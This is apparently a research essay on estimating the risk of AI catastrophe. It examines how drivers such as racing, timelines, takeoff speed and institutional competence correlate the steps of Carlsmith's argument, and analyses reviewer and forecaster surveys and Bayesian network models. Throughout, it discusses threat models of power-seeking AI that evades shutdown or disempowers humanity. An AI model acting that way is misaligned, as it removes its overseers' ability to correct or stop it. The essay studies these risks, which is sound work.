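If racing is the reason AGI comes early, the models' link between early arrival and fast takeoff may not hold. An early AGI suggests a fast takeoff mainly when it is early because the problem was easy. If it is early because companies poured in money, they have less room to increase spending further. The AI Futures Project assumes in its latest forecasts that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so the forecasts can't show how racing or regulation would change this link.

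### Racing and competence

Weak institutions allow races to continue. Somebody would have to impose the common rule in Gan's model and check that everyone follows it. A government that can't tell what developers are doing, or won't risk slowing them, leaves each company to face its rivals alone. Racing in turn discourages governments from acting, since any restriction might help a competitor abroad. Anthropic gave both competition and weak regulation as reasons for dropping its pause commitment, which is some direct evidence for these arguments. But a company has an interest in blaming outside pressure, so its explanation deserves only moderate weight.

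It can be hard to tell whether a failure comes from racing or incompetence. In the comments on Raemon's post, Soares recalled that people once said nobody would be foolish enough to connect a dangerous AI system to the internet. Companies then trained their systems on connected servers and, he wrote, ran safety tests only after training. Another commenter replied that some companies do run some of these tests during training. Soares took the practice as a sign that the world falls far short of basic competence, but a well-run company in a hurry might have done the same to save time. A forecaster who counts the episode as evidence of both racing and incompetence will overestimate the correlation between them. OpenAI has since removed live internet access from its most advanced training despite still having rivals, so competition did not make the practice unavoidable.

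Racing and low caution also overlap by definition. If a developer skips tests because a rival is close, that decision counts as both racing and low caution. Intense racing and low caution each shift deployment by 25 points in the estimates above, but adding the two shifts would count some decisions twice. To keep the drivers separate, caution should cover only what people would give up for safety if they had no rivals.

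The relation between racing and *ability* is less certain. Racing can take staff and time away from security and testing, but a government that sees AI as a strategic contest may also hire experts and inspect systems it would otherwise have ignored. Time probably affects ability more than racing does. Institutions tend to be less able if advanced AI arrives early because, as Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* argues, society then has less time to deal with the problems it would bring. The shift for short timelines already includes much of that effect.

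### A cluster and two drivers outside it

Short timelines, fast takeoff and intense racing plausibly form a cluster. Models support the link between timelines and takeoff, while racing is linked to both mainly by arguments about money and fear of losing. Low caution is closely related to racing. High capability probably belongs in the cluster too, because a feedback loop that produces a fast takeoff would also tend to advance AI further before the loop fades, though this link also rests on an argument rather than a model.

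We can see how much clustering could matter by using the shifts already estimated for timelines, takeoff and racing, giving each driver even odds, and keeping Carlsmith's 40, 65 and 38 percent as the overall rates for the last three steps. Multiplying those rates gives 9.9 percent. The true average is 12.0 percent if the three drivers are unrelated, 13.7 percent if each pair matches in 70 percent of worlds, and 16.2 percent if all three always match.

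Institutional ability is only partly linked to the cluster, since racing could either weaken or strengthen it. The difficulty of alignment is linked even less, because it is mostly a technical fact that competition and politics don't change. Its one plausible link is through the productivity of research, and this could offset some of the clustering. If fast takeoffs happened in worlds where alignment was easy enough to cancel their 15-point effect on alignment failure, the 13.7 percent would fall to 12.6. If intelligence has a simple core, the same link would raise the figure instead.

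## What forecasters' correlated estimates show

Nobody can observe how the drivers vary across possible worlds, and correlated forecasts don't show that the steps are dependent. Forecasters who think that alignment will probably fail often think that correction will fail too, but this is a correlation between their opinions, not between the events. The earlier pessimists and optimists gave correlated estimates even though they all considered the two steps independent. Forecasters can also think the steps strongly dependent and give uncorrelated estimates. If everyone in a group accepted the earlier table of 1,000 worlds, their answers would be identical and so wouldn't correlate.

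Forecasters' estimates for different steps may be correlated because forecasters disagree about a common cause. For example, someone who expects an intense race to build AI has a reason to raise several estimates at once. The estimates may also be correlated because some forecasters are generally more pessimistic than others. The correlation is evidence of what forecasters think connects the steps only if it comes from disagreement about a common cause.

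### Carlsmith's reviewers

Twelve people, including philosophers and forecasters, reviewed Carlsmith's report, and most gave their own probability for each premise. The table leaves out Soares, who combined several premises, and an anonymous reviewer whose answers were incomplete. Like Carlsmith's estimates, each figure assumes the earlier premises are true.

| | Possibility | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | Power-seeking | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
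|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
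| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
| Anonymous | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |

A 2023 forum post used the reviewers' answers to argue that people underestimate how closely the premises are connected. Its author converted each probability *p* to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which are 0 for 50 percent, 2.2 for 90 percent and 4.6 for 99 percent. On this scale, the change from 90 to 99 percent is about as large as the change from 50 to 90. Of the 15 pairs that the six premises form, 13 had a positive correlation. If the signs were fair coin tosses, 13 or more would be positive only 0.4 percent of the time.

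The author then told readers to put almost no trust in this result. The 15 correlations are not independent, since one person who gives high figures for every premise raises all 15. The author also wondered whether they would have included the calculation in the post if it had come out the other way.

The treatment of missing answers probably contributed to the correlation too. Soares gave 95 percent for the second and third premises together, and 95 percent for the last three together. The author divided each estimate evenly among its premises, giving 97.5 percent for each of the two and 98.3 percent for each of the three. Soares therefore counts as extremely pessimistic about five separate premises, although he gave only two numbers for them.

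We can use the table above to repeat the calculation without Soares. We should also leave out Thorstad, because his 0.1 percent for Alignment difficulty is −6.9 in log-odds, while nobody else's log-odds are below −1.8. That leaves ten people, or nine for Catastrophe.

| Correlation with | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | Power-seeking | Disempowerment | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | −0.31 | 0.80 | −0.45 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
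| Incentives | | −0.21 | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Alignment difficulty | | | −0.09 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Power-seeking | | | | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Disempowerment | | | | | 0.50 |

Eleven of the 15 pairs of estimates are positively correlated, and the average correlation across all pairs is about 0.26. If each forecaster's general optimism or pessimism strongly affected all their estimates, every correlation would be clearly positive, but four are negative.

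The forum post suggested that general beliefs about the world explain some of the correlations. People who think change tends to come in sudden jumps may expect both that alignment is hard and that a failure will get out of control (a correlation of 0.70). Those who think institutions rarely resist strong incentives may give high figures for both Incentives and Power-seeking (0.61). These beliefs resemble two of the drivers, takeoff speed and institutional competence. The highest correlation, between Possibility and Alignment difficulty, would fit a belief in short timelines.

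But ten people can't show much, and with 15 pairs to choose from, it is easy to find an explanation for whichever correlations come out highest. The correlation between Alignment difficulty and Disempowerment is 0.70, with a rough 95 percent range from 0.12 to 0.92. Even that range assumes the ten are a random sample of some larger group, which they are not. Adding Thorstad would raise the correlation to 0.90. The correlation of −0.09 between Alignment difficulty and Power-seeking is even less secure, since it becomes +0.32 if we drop the anonymous reviewer.

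That reviewer's answers, for example, don't follow a mood. The reviewer gave 80 percent or more to three of the premises but only 10 percent to Power-seeking, reasoning that warning shots would lead people to fix the problem before it did serious damage. Wallace put most of his doubt into the first premise and was more pessimistic than Carlsmith about Power-seeking and Disempowerment. The overlap between premises may also lower some correlations. If two reviewers agree about the overall danger but one counts a quick repair under Power-seeking and the other counts it under Disempowerment, the first will give a lower probability to Power-seeking and a higher one to Disempowerment than the second does.

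### Averaging people who disagree

Suppose a reader doesn't know which reviewer to believe, so she gives equal weight to the nine people who answered for all six premises, again excluding Thorstad. If she averages their answers for each premise and then multiplies the averages, she gets 7.5 percent. If she multiplies each person's answers and then averages the products, she gets 11.8 percent. The second method is correct, as it was for the newcomer who couldn't choose between pessimists and optimists.

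Kokotajlo is responsible for about half of that gap. Without him the two figures are 5.7 and 7.8 percent.

Kokotajlo's answers are more direct evidence of what one forecaster thinks about dependence. His six figures multiply to 44 percent, but he put the overall risk at 65 percent. He worried that splitting an argument into stages leads to answers that are too low, so he may have felt that his later figures didn't fully reflect the earlier ones. Or he may have been allowing for routes to catastrophe that the premises don't cover, though the overall question was meant to exclude them.

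### The superforecasters' answers

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked a group of superforecasters nearly the same questions. They answered alone, then discussed the questions on a shared platform, and made their final revisions in May 2023. Carlsmith published the medians.

| | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% |
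| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% |
| Power-seeking | 65% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Overall | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises and far more optimistic about the last three. They thought people would probably build the systems and find them hard to align, but would then avoid a disaster or recover from it. General optimism about AI would have lowered all six estimates, so their answers seem better explained by a high opinion of institutions and a different value judgement on the last premise.

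This comparison is between a group and one man. Individual superforecasters could still have differed from one another in mood, and the medians would not show it.

The six medians multiply to about 0.2 percent, a fifth of the 1 percent that the group gave overall. The superforecasters may have thought the later premises more closely tied to the earlier ones than their separate answers implied, but medians also don't multiply the way one person's probabilities do. Suppose three forecasters estimate the probabilities of two steps. One gives 5 and 40 percent, another 40 and 5 percent, and the third 5 and 5 percent. The median for each step is 5 percent, and these medians multiply to 0.25 percent. The forecasters' own products are 2, 2 and 0.25 percent, so the median product is 2 percent, eight times as high, even though their opinions about the two steps are negatively correlated.

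So the fivefold gap doesn't show that the superforecasters saw a dependence they had left out of their answers. To find out, we need to compare each person's overall estimate with the product of their own estimates for the steps. Good Judgment did ask whether the two differed and in which direction, which we can't work out from the medians.

The wording of a question can also change the answer a great deal. The same superforecasters gave AGI only a 40 percent chance of arriving by 2070, half of what they gave Possibility. The definitions differ, but Carlsmith wasn't sure they differed enough to justify such a gap. If AGI did arrive by 2070, the superforecasters put the chance that out-of-control AGI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200 at 6 percent. Multiplying the two chances gives 2.4 percent, more than twice their figure for the six premises, though it covers 130 more years.

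### Tools and agents

Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics, for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that their beliefs formed two clusters. Experts in the first cluster saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future AI systems will have no goals of their own, that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", and that people overstate the risk of catastrophe. Those in the second saw AI as an uncontrollable agent, expected advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation, and thought researchers should worry about catastrophic risks.

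The belief about whether AI systems will have goals bears on the first two steps, and the belief about whether people can turn them off bears on correction. Anyone who thinks of AI as a tool has a reason to be optimistic about all these steps, and that reason is a claim about the technology that could be true or false. The clusters therefore look more like disagreement about a common cause than differences in mood. Some of the correlation may be logical, though, because a system without goals has no motive to resist being turned off.

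The experts didn't divide neatly into optimists and pessimists. Seventy-seven percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both. Views on whether AI systems might deserve moral concern were largely unrelated to either cluster.

Field also found that people who knew less about AI safety were less worried, and suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. Only 15 percent of those who knew the term "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise systems more capable than people, agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest. But people who aren't worried have less reason to read about safety. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated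 was only 0.23. When Field had the experts read one of four short articles, their opinions hardly changed, though the articles were too short to teach anyone the field of AI safety.

About one in ten of the people Field emailed responded. Safety researchers made up only 9 percent of the sample, and most of them came from the Cambridge fellowship where Field did the work. They may share opinions just because they trained together.

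In a February 2026 survey of 59 people at a meeting on existential risk, those who expected AGI sooner tended to see more risk, but the correlation was only 0.25, low enough that chance could nearly explain it. One critic noted that the organisers had invited people with similar views and given them the same essays to read. Choosing people who already agree can weaken a correlation by removing much of the variation, and giving them the same essays can create new correlations.

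### Where two groups parted

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt to learn why people disagree so much. Eleven sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and 11 worried experts spent eight weeks in spring 2023 reading, forecasting and arguing with one another. At the start, the median sceptic put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.1 percent and the median worried expert at 25 percent. At the end, the figures were 0.12 and 20 percent.

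The two groups agreed about the first step. The sceptics gave a 90 percent chance, and the worried experts 88 percent, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95 percent of economically relevant kinds of mental work. They disagreed about how long AI would then take to go far beyond human ability, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be for AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The worried experts' median estimate of when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

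Three of those four disagreements closely match drivers discussed above: takeoff speed, the difficulty of alignment and the competence of institutions. People who took the more worried side in one disagreement tended to take it in the others too, which is what mood would produce. But the sceptics were not cheerful about AI in general. They saw a 30 percent chance that AI would lead to a very bad outcome, such as extinction or a halving of the population, within the next thousand years. The worried experts put the chance at 40 percent, so the two groups differed mostly about when it would happen.

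A more general disagreement may lie behind the others. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried experts started from what happened to large mammals when humans arrived. The worried experts also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. These are differences in how people reason rather than facts about AI, and they could make forecasters' estimates correlate across every step even if the steps themselves were unrelated.

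Social influence could do the same. A change of mind among their peers was one of the events that would most change participants' own minds. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks this is probably because participants would assume their peers had learned something new. That would be reasonable, but ten forecasters who agree may then be relying on the judgement of two or three.

The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would bring the two groups closer. The best candidate was whether METR or a similar organisation would find dangerous abilities in AI, such as evading shutdown, but they expected the answer to remove only about 5 percent of the disagreement. The organisers did not ask how such events depend on one another. They presumed that evidence of power-seeking is more likely if AI can write and deploy other AI systems, but had no estimate of how much more likely.

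### Asking under a stated setting

Researchers could distinguish disagreement about a driver from mood by asking each forecaster about every step twice, once supposing the driver is high and once supposing it is low. The table below shows two pairs of imaginary forecasters. In each cell, the first figure is for alignment failure and the second is for correction failure.

| | No setting stated | If racing is intense | If racing is mild |
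|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, who expects intense racing | 52%, 42% | 60%, 50% | 20%, 10% |
| Bob, who expects mild racing | 28%, 18% | 60%, 50% | 20%, 10% |
| Cat, who is gloomy | 52%, 42% | 52%, 42% | 52%, 42% |
| Dan, who is cheerful | 28%, 18% | 28%, 18% | 28%, 18% |

An ordinary survey would record only the first column, where Ann gives the same answer as Cat, and Bob the same answer as Dan. Ann puts the chance of intense racing at 80 percent and Bob puts it at 20 percent, but they agree completely once we tell them how intense the racing is. Cat and Dan still disagree as much as before. Ann and Bob also each think that racing connects the steps, since their answers change with its intensity, while Cat and Dan do not. To learn how large a shift someone believes in, we have to compare the answers within a row.

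Real forecasters will be somewhere in between. Two people could also agree about how likely intense racing is but disagree about its effects. Both would then change their answers, but by different amounts.

No survey has yet asked about all the steps in this way, but some have asked about overall risk. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel in May and June 2026 about the probability of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert gave a 2 percent chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10 percent if it is rapid. The same people answered for both scenarios, so constant optimism or pessimism can't explain the difference.

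The panel also estimated the risk of an equally deadly catastrophe from any cause, which gives a rough check on whether assuming rapid progress made the experts more pessimistic about everything. With rapid progress, the median estimate was 15 percent, and the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total to AI, which leaves about 5 percent for other causes. With slow progress, the median expert attributed about 30 percent of the total to AI. If AI's 2 percent is about 30 percent of the total, the total is around 7 percent, which again leaves about 5 percent for other causes. Medians don't add up exactly, so this is approximate, but it suggests that the experts changed their estimate for AI and not for other causes.

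People who see a slow and a rapid scenario side by side may feel they should give different answers. Researchers could test for this effect by showing each scenario to a different, randomly chosen group. A single estimate of the probability of catastrophe also can't show whether rapid progress makes alignment, deployment or correction worse.

### Disagreement that remains

Surveys of this kind can also show how much of forecasters' disagreement is about the driver. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists how likely slow, moderate and rapid AI progress are, and what would happen to the US economy in each case. They attributed 0.3 percent of the total variance in forecasts of economic growth up to 2030 to disagreement about how fast AI will progress, and 16.1 percent to disagreement about growth at a given rate of progress. Nearly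 all the rest came from the economists' uncertainty about their own answers.

So telling these economists how fast AI would progress would have resolved very little of their disagreement. If forecasts of catastrophe are similar, most of the correlation among Carlsmith's reviewers comes from different views about what the drivers do, or from mood, rather than from different views about which setting we are in. That similarity is far from certain, because forecasting growth is very different from forecasting catastrophe.

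Karger and colleagues point out that two people may picture different things when they read the same scenario, which weakens the method. One may imagine AI that just qualifies as rapid progress, while the other imagines something far beyond it. The calculation then counts a disagreement about the AI itself as one about its effects. The problem would probably be worse with "intense racing". A precise setting, such as "the leading developers spend half as much time on testing as they would without rivals", would reduce it.

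### Other checks for mood

Asking about unrelated dangers is another way to detect mood. If people who are pessimistic about AI are equally pessimistic about asteroids and earthquakes, their opinions about AI probably partly reflect temperament. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 came close to testing this, since it also covered nuclear weapons and biological risks. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 6 percent chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster 1 percent. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the specialists were more pessimistic overall, and especially about AI. That is consistent with a general difference in outlook plus a further difference specific to AI. But nuclear weapons and pandemics are imperfect tests of temperament,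 because a low opinion of governments is a good reason to worry about them as well as AI.

A simpler check is to ask a forecaster how likely correction is to fail if alignment has failed, and how likely people would be to mishandle a dangerous failure if alignment had mostly gone well. Cat would answer 42 percent to both questions. A forecaster who believes in a common cause would give a higher figure for the first, whether she is optimistic or pessimistic overall. Carlsmith's reviewers answered only the first kind of question.

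We can't remove mood from the reviewers' answers by subtracting each person's average log-odds from all six, because the subtraction creates negative correlations. Each person's remaining figures must add up to zero, so a high one always comes with lower ones elsewhere. With six equally variable premises, the correlations would average −0.2 even if the original answers had been unrelated.

We will also be able to check some of these forecasts. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and the experts gave 9 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* notes that AI has since progressed on benchmarks faster than expected. That is some reason not to rely on the superforecasters' timelines from that period. It is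 much weaker evidence about their 5 percent estimate for Disempowerment, which depends on how people behave after a disaster that hasn't happened.

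## Putting the drivers into a probabilistic model

To build a model, a forecaster who gives separate estimates for intense and mild racing also has to estimate how likely each level of racing is and combine the results. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith recommended turning the factors behind correlated premises "into premises in themselves", and he hoped to work on such a version of his argument.

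Soares suggested to Carlsmith that, to survive until 2070, humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a research culture that handles alignment competently. Someone trying to sound suitably uncertain might assign these conditions probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent, which multiply to a 22.5 percent chance of survival. Carlsmith objected that none of the three is strictly necessary. People might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, and a mediocre research community might still solve an easy problem.

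His objection applies to any driver. Intense racing makes several steps more likely but doesn't guarantee any of them, so we can't just add it to the list of things that must happen. We need a probability for each step under every combination of drivers, and a Bayesian network can organise those probabilities.

### Nodes, arrows and tables

A *Bayesian network* is a diagram of uncertain facts with probabilities attached. Each fact is a node, and an arrow from one node to another means that the second depends directly on the first. The first is called a *parent node* of the second. Every node has a table that gives its probabilities for each combination of its parents' values. A yes-or-no node without parents needs only one probability.

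We find the probability of a complete outcome by multiplying together the matching entry from each table. This is a shorter form of the chain rule in Carlsmith's argument, because each node is conditional only on its parents rather than on everything that came before. Each missing arrow is therefore an assumption about the world. For example, a modeller who draws no arrow from racing to correction is assuming that racing has no direct effect on whether people catch a failure.

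### A network with two drivers

Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that racing (R) is intense and a 40 percent chance that alignment is hard to verify (V). R and V are independent, so no arrow connects them. Assume also that developers build the systems, which leaves alignment failure, deployment and correction as the remaining steps. Arrows run from V to all three, from R to alignment failure and deployment, and from each step to the next. The figures are invented, and the model omits any direct effect of racing on correction to keep the example small.

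| | Chance of this combination | Alignment fails | Deployed, if alignment fails | Correction missed, if both happen | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R and V | 20% | 80% | 90% | 60% | 43.2% |
| V only | 20% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 21.6% |
| R only | 30% | 40% | 50% | 20% | 4.0% |
| Neither | 30% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.8% |

The total is the average of the last column, weighted by the chance of each combination:

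0.2 × 0.432 + 0.2 × 0.216 + 0.3 × 0.040 + 0.3 × 0.008

= 0.0864 + 0.0432 + 0.0120 + 0.0024 = 0.144

This is the one-driver calculation with four cases instead of two. Averaging each step's column first gives 46, 51 and 36 percent, and multiplying those averages gives 8.4 percent instead of 14.4.

We can also use the network to reason from effects back to causes. If we learn that alignment failed, the probability that racing was intense rises from 50 to 61 percent. If we then learn that alignment was hard to check, it drops to 57 percent, because poor tests already explain part of the failure. If we instead learn that alignment was easy to check, it rises to 67 percent. Statisticians call this *explaining away*. The two drivers are independent at first, but they become slightly negatively correlated once we know about a failure that either could have caused.

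### Which driver to study

Suppose researchers could find out the true setting of one driver. The table shows what would happen to the estimate.

| If we learn that | Calculation | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment is hard to check | 0.5 × 43.2 + 0.5 × 21.6 | 32.4% |
| Alignment is easy to check | 0.5 × 4.0 + 0.5 × 0.8 | 2.4% |
| Racing is intense | 0.4 × 43.2 + 0.6 × 4.0 | 19.7% |
| Racing is mild | 0.4 × 21.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 | 9.1% |

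The expected risk stays at 14.4 whichever question is settled, since 0.4 × 32.4 + 0.6 × 2.4 = 14.4 and the midpoint of 19.7 and 9.1 is also 14.4. But settling V moves the estimate much further than settling the other question, because V affects all three steps and triples the chance that people miss the correction.

A larger shift in the risk estimate is useful if it changes what somebody does. For example, a government might be able to prevent the catastrophe with a very expensive pause, and think the pause worthwhile if the risk is above 20 percent. At 14.4 percent, it would not pause. Learning that racing is intense would leave the estimate just below 20 percent, so research that could only settle R would not affect the decision. If the government learned that alignment is hard to check, the estimate would rise above 20 percent and it would pause.

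The driver most worth studying may not be the easiest one to change. Governments can influence racing through laws and agreements, while the difficulty of checking alignment (V) is partly a technical fact. But the benefit of reducing racing depends on V. Going from intense to mild racing lowers the risk by 21.6 percentage points if alignment is hard to check, and by only 3.2 if it is easy. So even someone mainly interested in a treaty to slow the race has a reason to find out how well anyone can test these systems.

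### Models built since 2016

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) presents the argument as a fault tree, a diagram that works backward from a disaster to the combinations of failures that could cause it. In the model, called ASI-PATH, six conditions must hold for a catastrophe to occur. For example, people must build an AI that can improve itself, and both containment and attempts to give the AI safe goals must fail. The model combines the fault tree with influence diagrams, which are Bayesian networks with extra nodes for decisions.

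One of those decisions is whether to set up boards that review risky research. Arrows run from the boards both to the creation of the AI and to whether its developers do without containment, so the boards are a parent of two steps. Unlike most drivers, though, a decision has a setting that is known to whoever makes it, and a driver whose setting is known creates no dependence between those steps.

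The drivers that nobody chooses appear mostly in the text rather than the diagrams. Barrett and Baum explain that some methods of making an AI's goals safe need a slow takeoff, because people have to train the AI while it improves. Takeoff speed therefore affects both goals and containment, but the diagrams show fast and slow takeoff only as two ways for containment to fail. The model also has no probabilities, since every node is either true or false. Two junctions are labeled "AND/OR?" because nobody knew whether one safety measure would be enough or developers would need them all.

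*Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (Cottier and Shah, 2019) maps what researchers disagree about. Each box in the diagram contains a question, such as whether the first AGI will act like a single agent with goals or whether capability will jump suddenly. The question about jumps works much like a parent node, because a jump would leave less opportunity to correct course and would undermine the hope of using trial and error to make AI systems accept correction. But the arrows stand for "flows of evidence or soft relations", and the map has no numbers. One reader noticed that all the questions were technical. There is no box for whether AI researchers will be careful by default, which could affect every step.

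*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes a project that extended this map and turned it into software that can take probability estimates. Davidmanheim (2021), in *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*, hoped that people could use the result for planning and decisions. Drivers do appear as parents in this model, because hypotheses about AI's development feed into the ways it might fail. The software was ready before the project had many estimates to enter, and in 2021 collecting them from experts was still largely a plan. According to *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a thesis chapter, a demonstration included Carlsmith's argument as an "inside view" alongside more general prior estimates.

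That thesis, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, describes a system for extracting such networks from written arguments, which could save modellers months of work. It would help less with common causes, because it can't extract a driver that the writer never mentioned. *AI X-Risk Integrating on the Shoulders of Giants* works by hand through a network for catastrophe from misaligned AI, using illustrative figures, to show which uncertainties are most worth resolving.

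The most thorough attempt to estimate real numbers concerns people who use AI to attack computers, not AI that escapes control. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) builds networks for nine kinds of attack, including ransomware and sabotage. Like the catastrophe argument, each attack is a chain of steps that must all succeed. At the top of each network are benchmark scores, which record the hardest test task an AI can complete. These scores are parents of the chances of success at the various steps, the number of attackers and the damage they do. Murray and colleagues note that including AI capability as an explicit driver helps to account for the correlation between steps.

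Nine security experts supplied the numbers for one ransomware scenario. For all nine scenarios, the researchers also used simulated experts, copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 playing five different specialists. In seven of them, the AI systems of late 2025 increased the expected damage. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures.

To handle disagreement between experts, they use one expert's answers throughout each run of their simulation, so an expert's high figures for several steps all appear in the same run. Averaging the experts' answers step by step would have lost that correlation, as it did for Carlsmith's reviewers. However, their networks can't support all the reasoning in the two-driver example, because the networks give the chance that a whole attack succeeds but not how success at one step should change our estimate for another.

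Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, intend their method to cover loss of control too, but have tested it mainly on cyberattacks. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a report on a workshop with 22 experts, point out that cybersecurity has a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods and that loss of control has nothing similar. Anyone who models loss of control therefore has to choose the steps and drivers from scratch, which makes the method hard to transfer.

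The workshop report contains no risk model or estimates of its own. Its main finding about dependence is that most current models treat their quantities as independent, an assumption it calls "rarely justified". For instance, an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at avoiding detection. Modellers have a practical reason to assume independence, since the number of pairs that might be correlated rises from 10 with five quantities to 45 with ten.

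### Filling in the tables

Using drivers leaves fewer correlations to estimate, but each step then needs a large table of probabilities. A step that depends on six yes-or-no drivers needs 2⁶ = 64 probabilities, one for each combination of drivers. Splitting alignment difficulty into its two kinds, and institutions into ability and caution, gives eight drivers and 256 probabilities per step. Many of these are for worlds that nobody has thought about, such as one with early AGI, a slow takeoff, mild racing, and institutions that are cautious but incapable.

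The ransomware scenario shows how much work this involves. Each expert had to make 50 best guesses, covering ten quantities at five levels of AI capability. Each guess needed a range, a level of confidence and an explanation, and the experts had to review their guesses after a discussion. Murray and colleagues write that this takes weeks or months. They approached 43 experts to find nine. One of the nine apparently overlooked the starting figure for attacks without AI and gave an estimate for attacks *with* AI that was a third as high.

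Simulated experts are much quicker than human experts. Their probability estimates were within 6 percent of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were often lower, by as much as 70 percent. A further problem with using them for a question about AI takeover is that the evidence would come from a system similar to the ones under suspicion.

Modellers can cut the number of entries with a rule called *noisy-OR*. Each driver that is present has its own independent chance of causing the failure, and a single success is enough. If q₁, q₂ and so on are those chances, and q₀ is the chance of failure from causes outside the list, then

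P(failure) = 1 − (1 − q₀) × (1 − q₁) × (1 − q₂) × …

with a factor for each driver that is present. Six drivers now need seven numbers instead of 64. Murray and colleagues use a similar formula where any one of several techniques is enough for an attacker to complete a step.

In the two-driver example, alignment fails 20 percent of the time with neither driver, so q₀ is 0.2. To get 40 percent with racing alone and 60 percent with V alone, their chances have to be 0.25 and 0.5. The rule then gives a figure for both together:

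1 − 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.70

The original table has 80 percent. For deployment with both drivers, the rule gives 75 percent where the table has 90. Using the rule's two figures lowers the total risk from 14.4 to 12.1 percent. The difference comes from an *interaction* between the drivers, which noisy-OR can't represent. Developers in a hurry, for example, may be especially likely to trust a poor test. In this form, noisy-OR also can't represent a driver that makes failure less likely, such as a series of small accidents that makes governments more cautious.

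The shortcut does not change the ranking of the drivers. Settling V would still move the estimate further, to about 27 or 2 percent, while settling R would move it to 15 or 9 percent. Jackson and colleagues argue that such agreement between models can matter more for decisions than the accuracy of any one total, and recommend building several models of the same risk. I find this persuasive for the catastrophe argument, where nobody can check a total against past cases.

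It also helps to check which entries most affect the total before spending months estimating all of them. If we raise the chance of a missed correction from 60 to 70 percent in the case where alignment is hard to check, the total rises from 14.4 to 16.6 percent. If we instead raise the chance of alignment failure from 20 to 30 percent in the case where neither driver is present, the total rises only to 14.5 percent. An expert with limited time should therefore work on the correction figure first.

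*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) recommends using broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of precise probabilities when data are scarce. These bands work well for rare events but are less useful for most of the steps here, because a band from 10 to 100 percent would include nearly every figure in the table.

### Vague drivers and forgotten ones

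As in a survey, experts can read a vague label such as "intense racing" differently. Nobody could score their forecasts either, because nobody could say afterwards whether racing had been intense. The benchmark node in the cyber networks avoids this, because an AI either completes a given task or it doesn't. But a node that is easy to define may not capture what matters. Murray and colleagues had no suitable benchmark for tricking people into giving up their passwords, so they had to rely on scores from other hacking tasks. Similarly, a racing node defined by the time spent on testing would miss a company that tests for as long as ever but ignores the results.

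The drivers can also change in response to events. Racing may cause an accident, which makes governments more cautious, which slows the race. The arrows in a Bayesian network can't form a loop like this one. A modeller can instead use separate nodes for each year, so that racing in 2027 affects accidents in 2027, which affect racing in 2028. Each extra year adds another set of tables to fill in.

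Forgetting a driver can do more damage than any of this. Suppose a modeller includes racing but never thinks about how hard alignment is to check. She estimates each step's average rate correctly for intense and for mild racing, and assumes that nothing else connects the steps:

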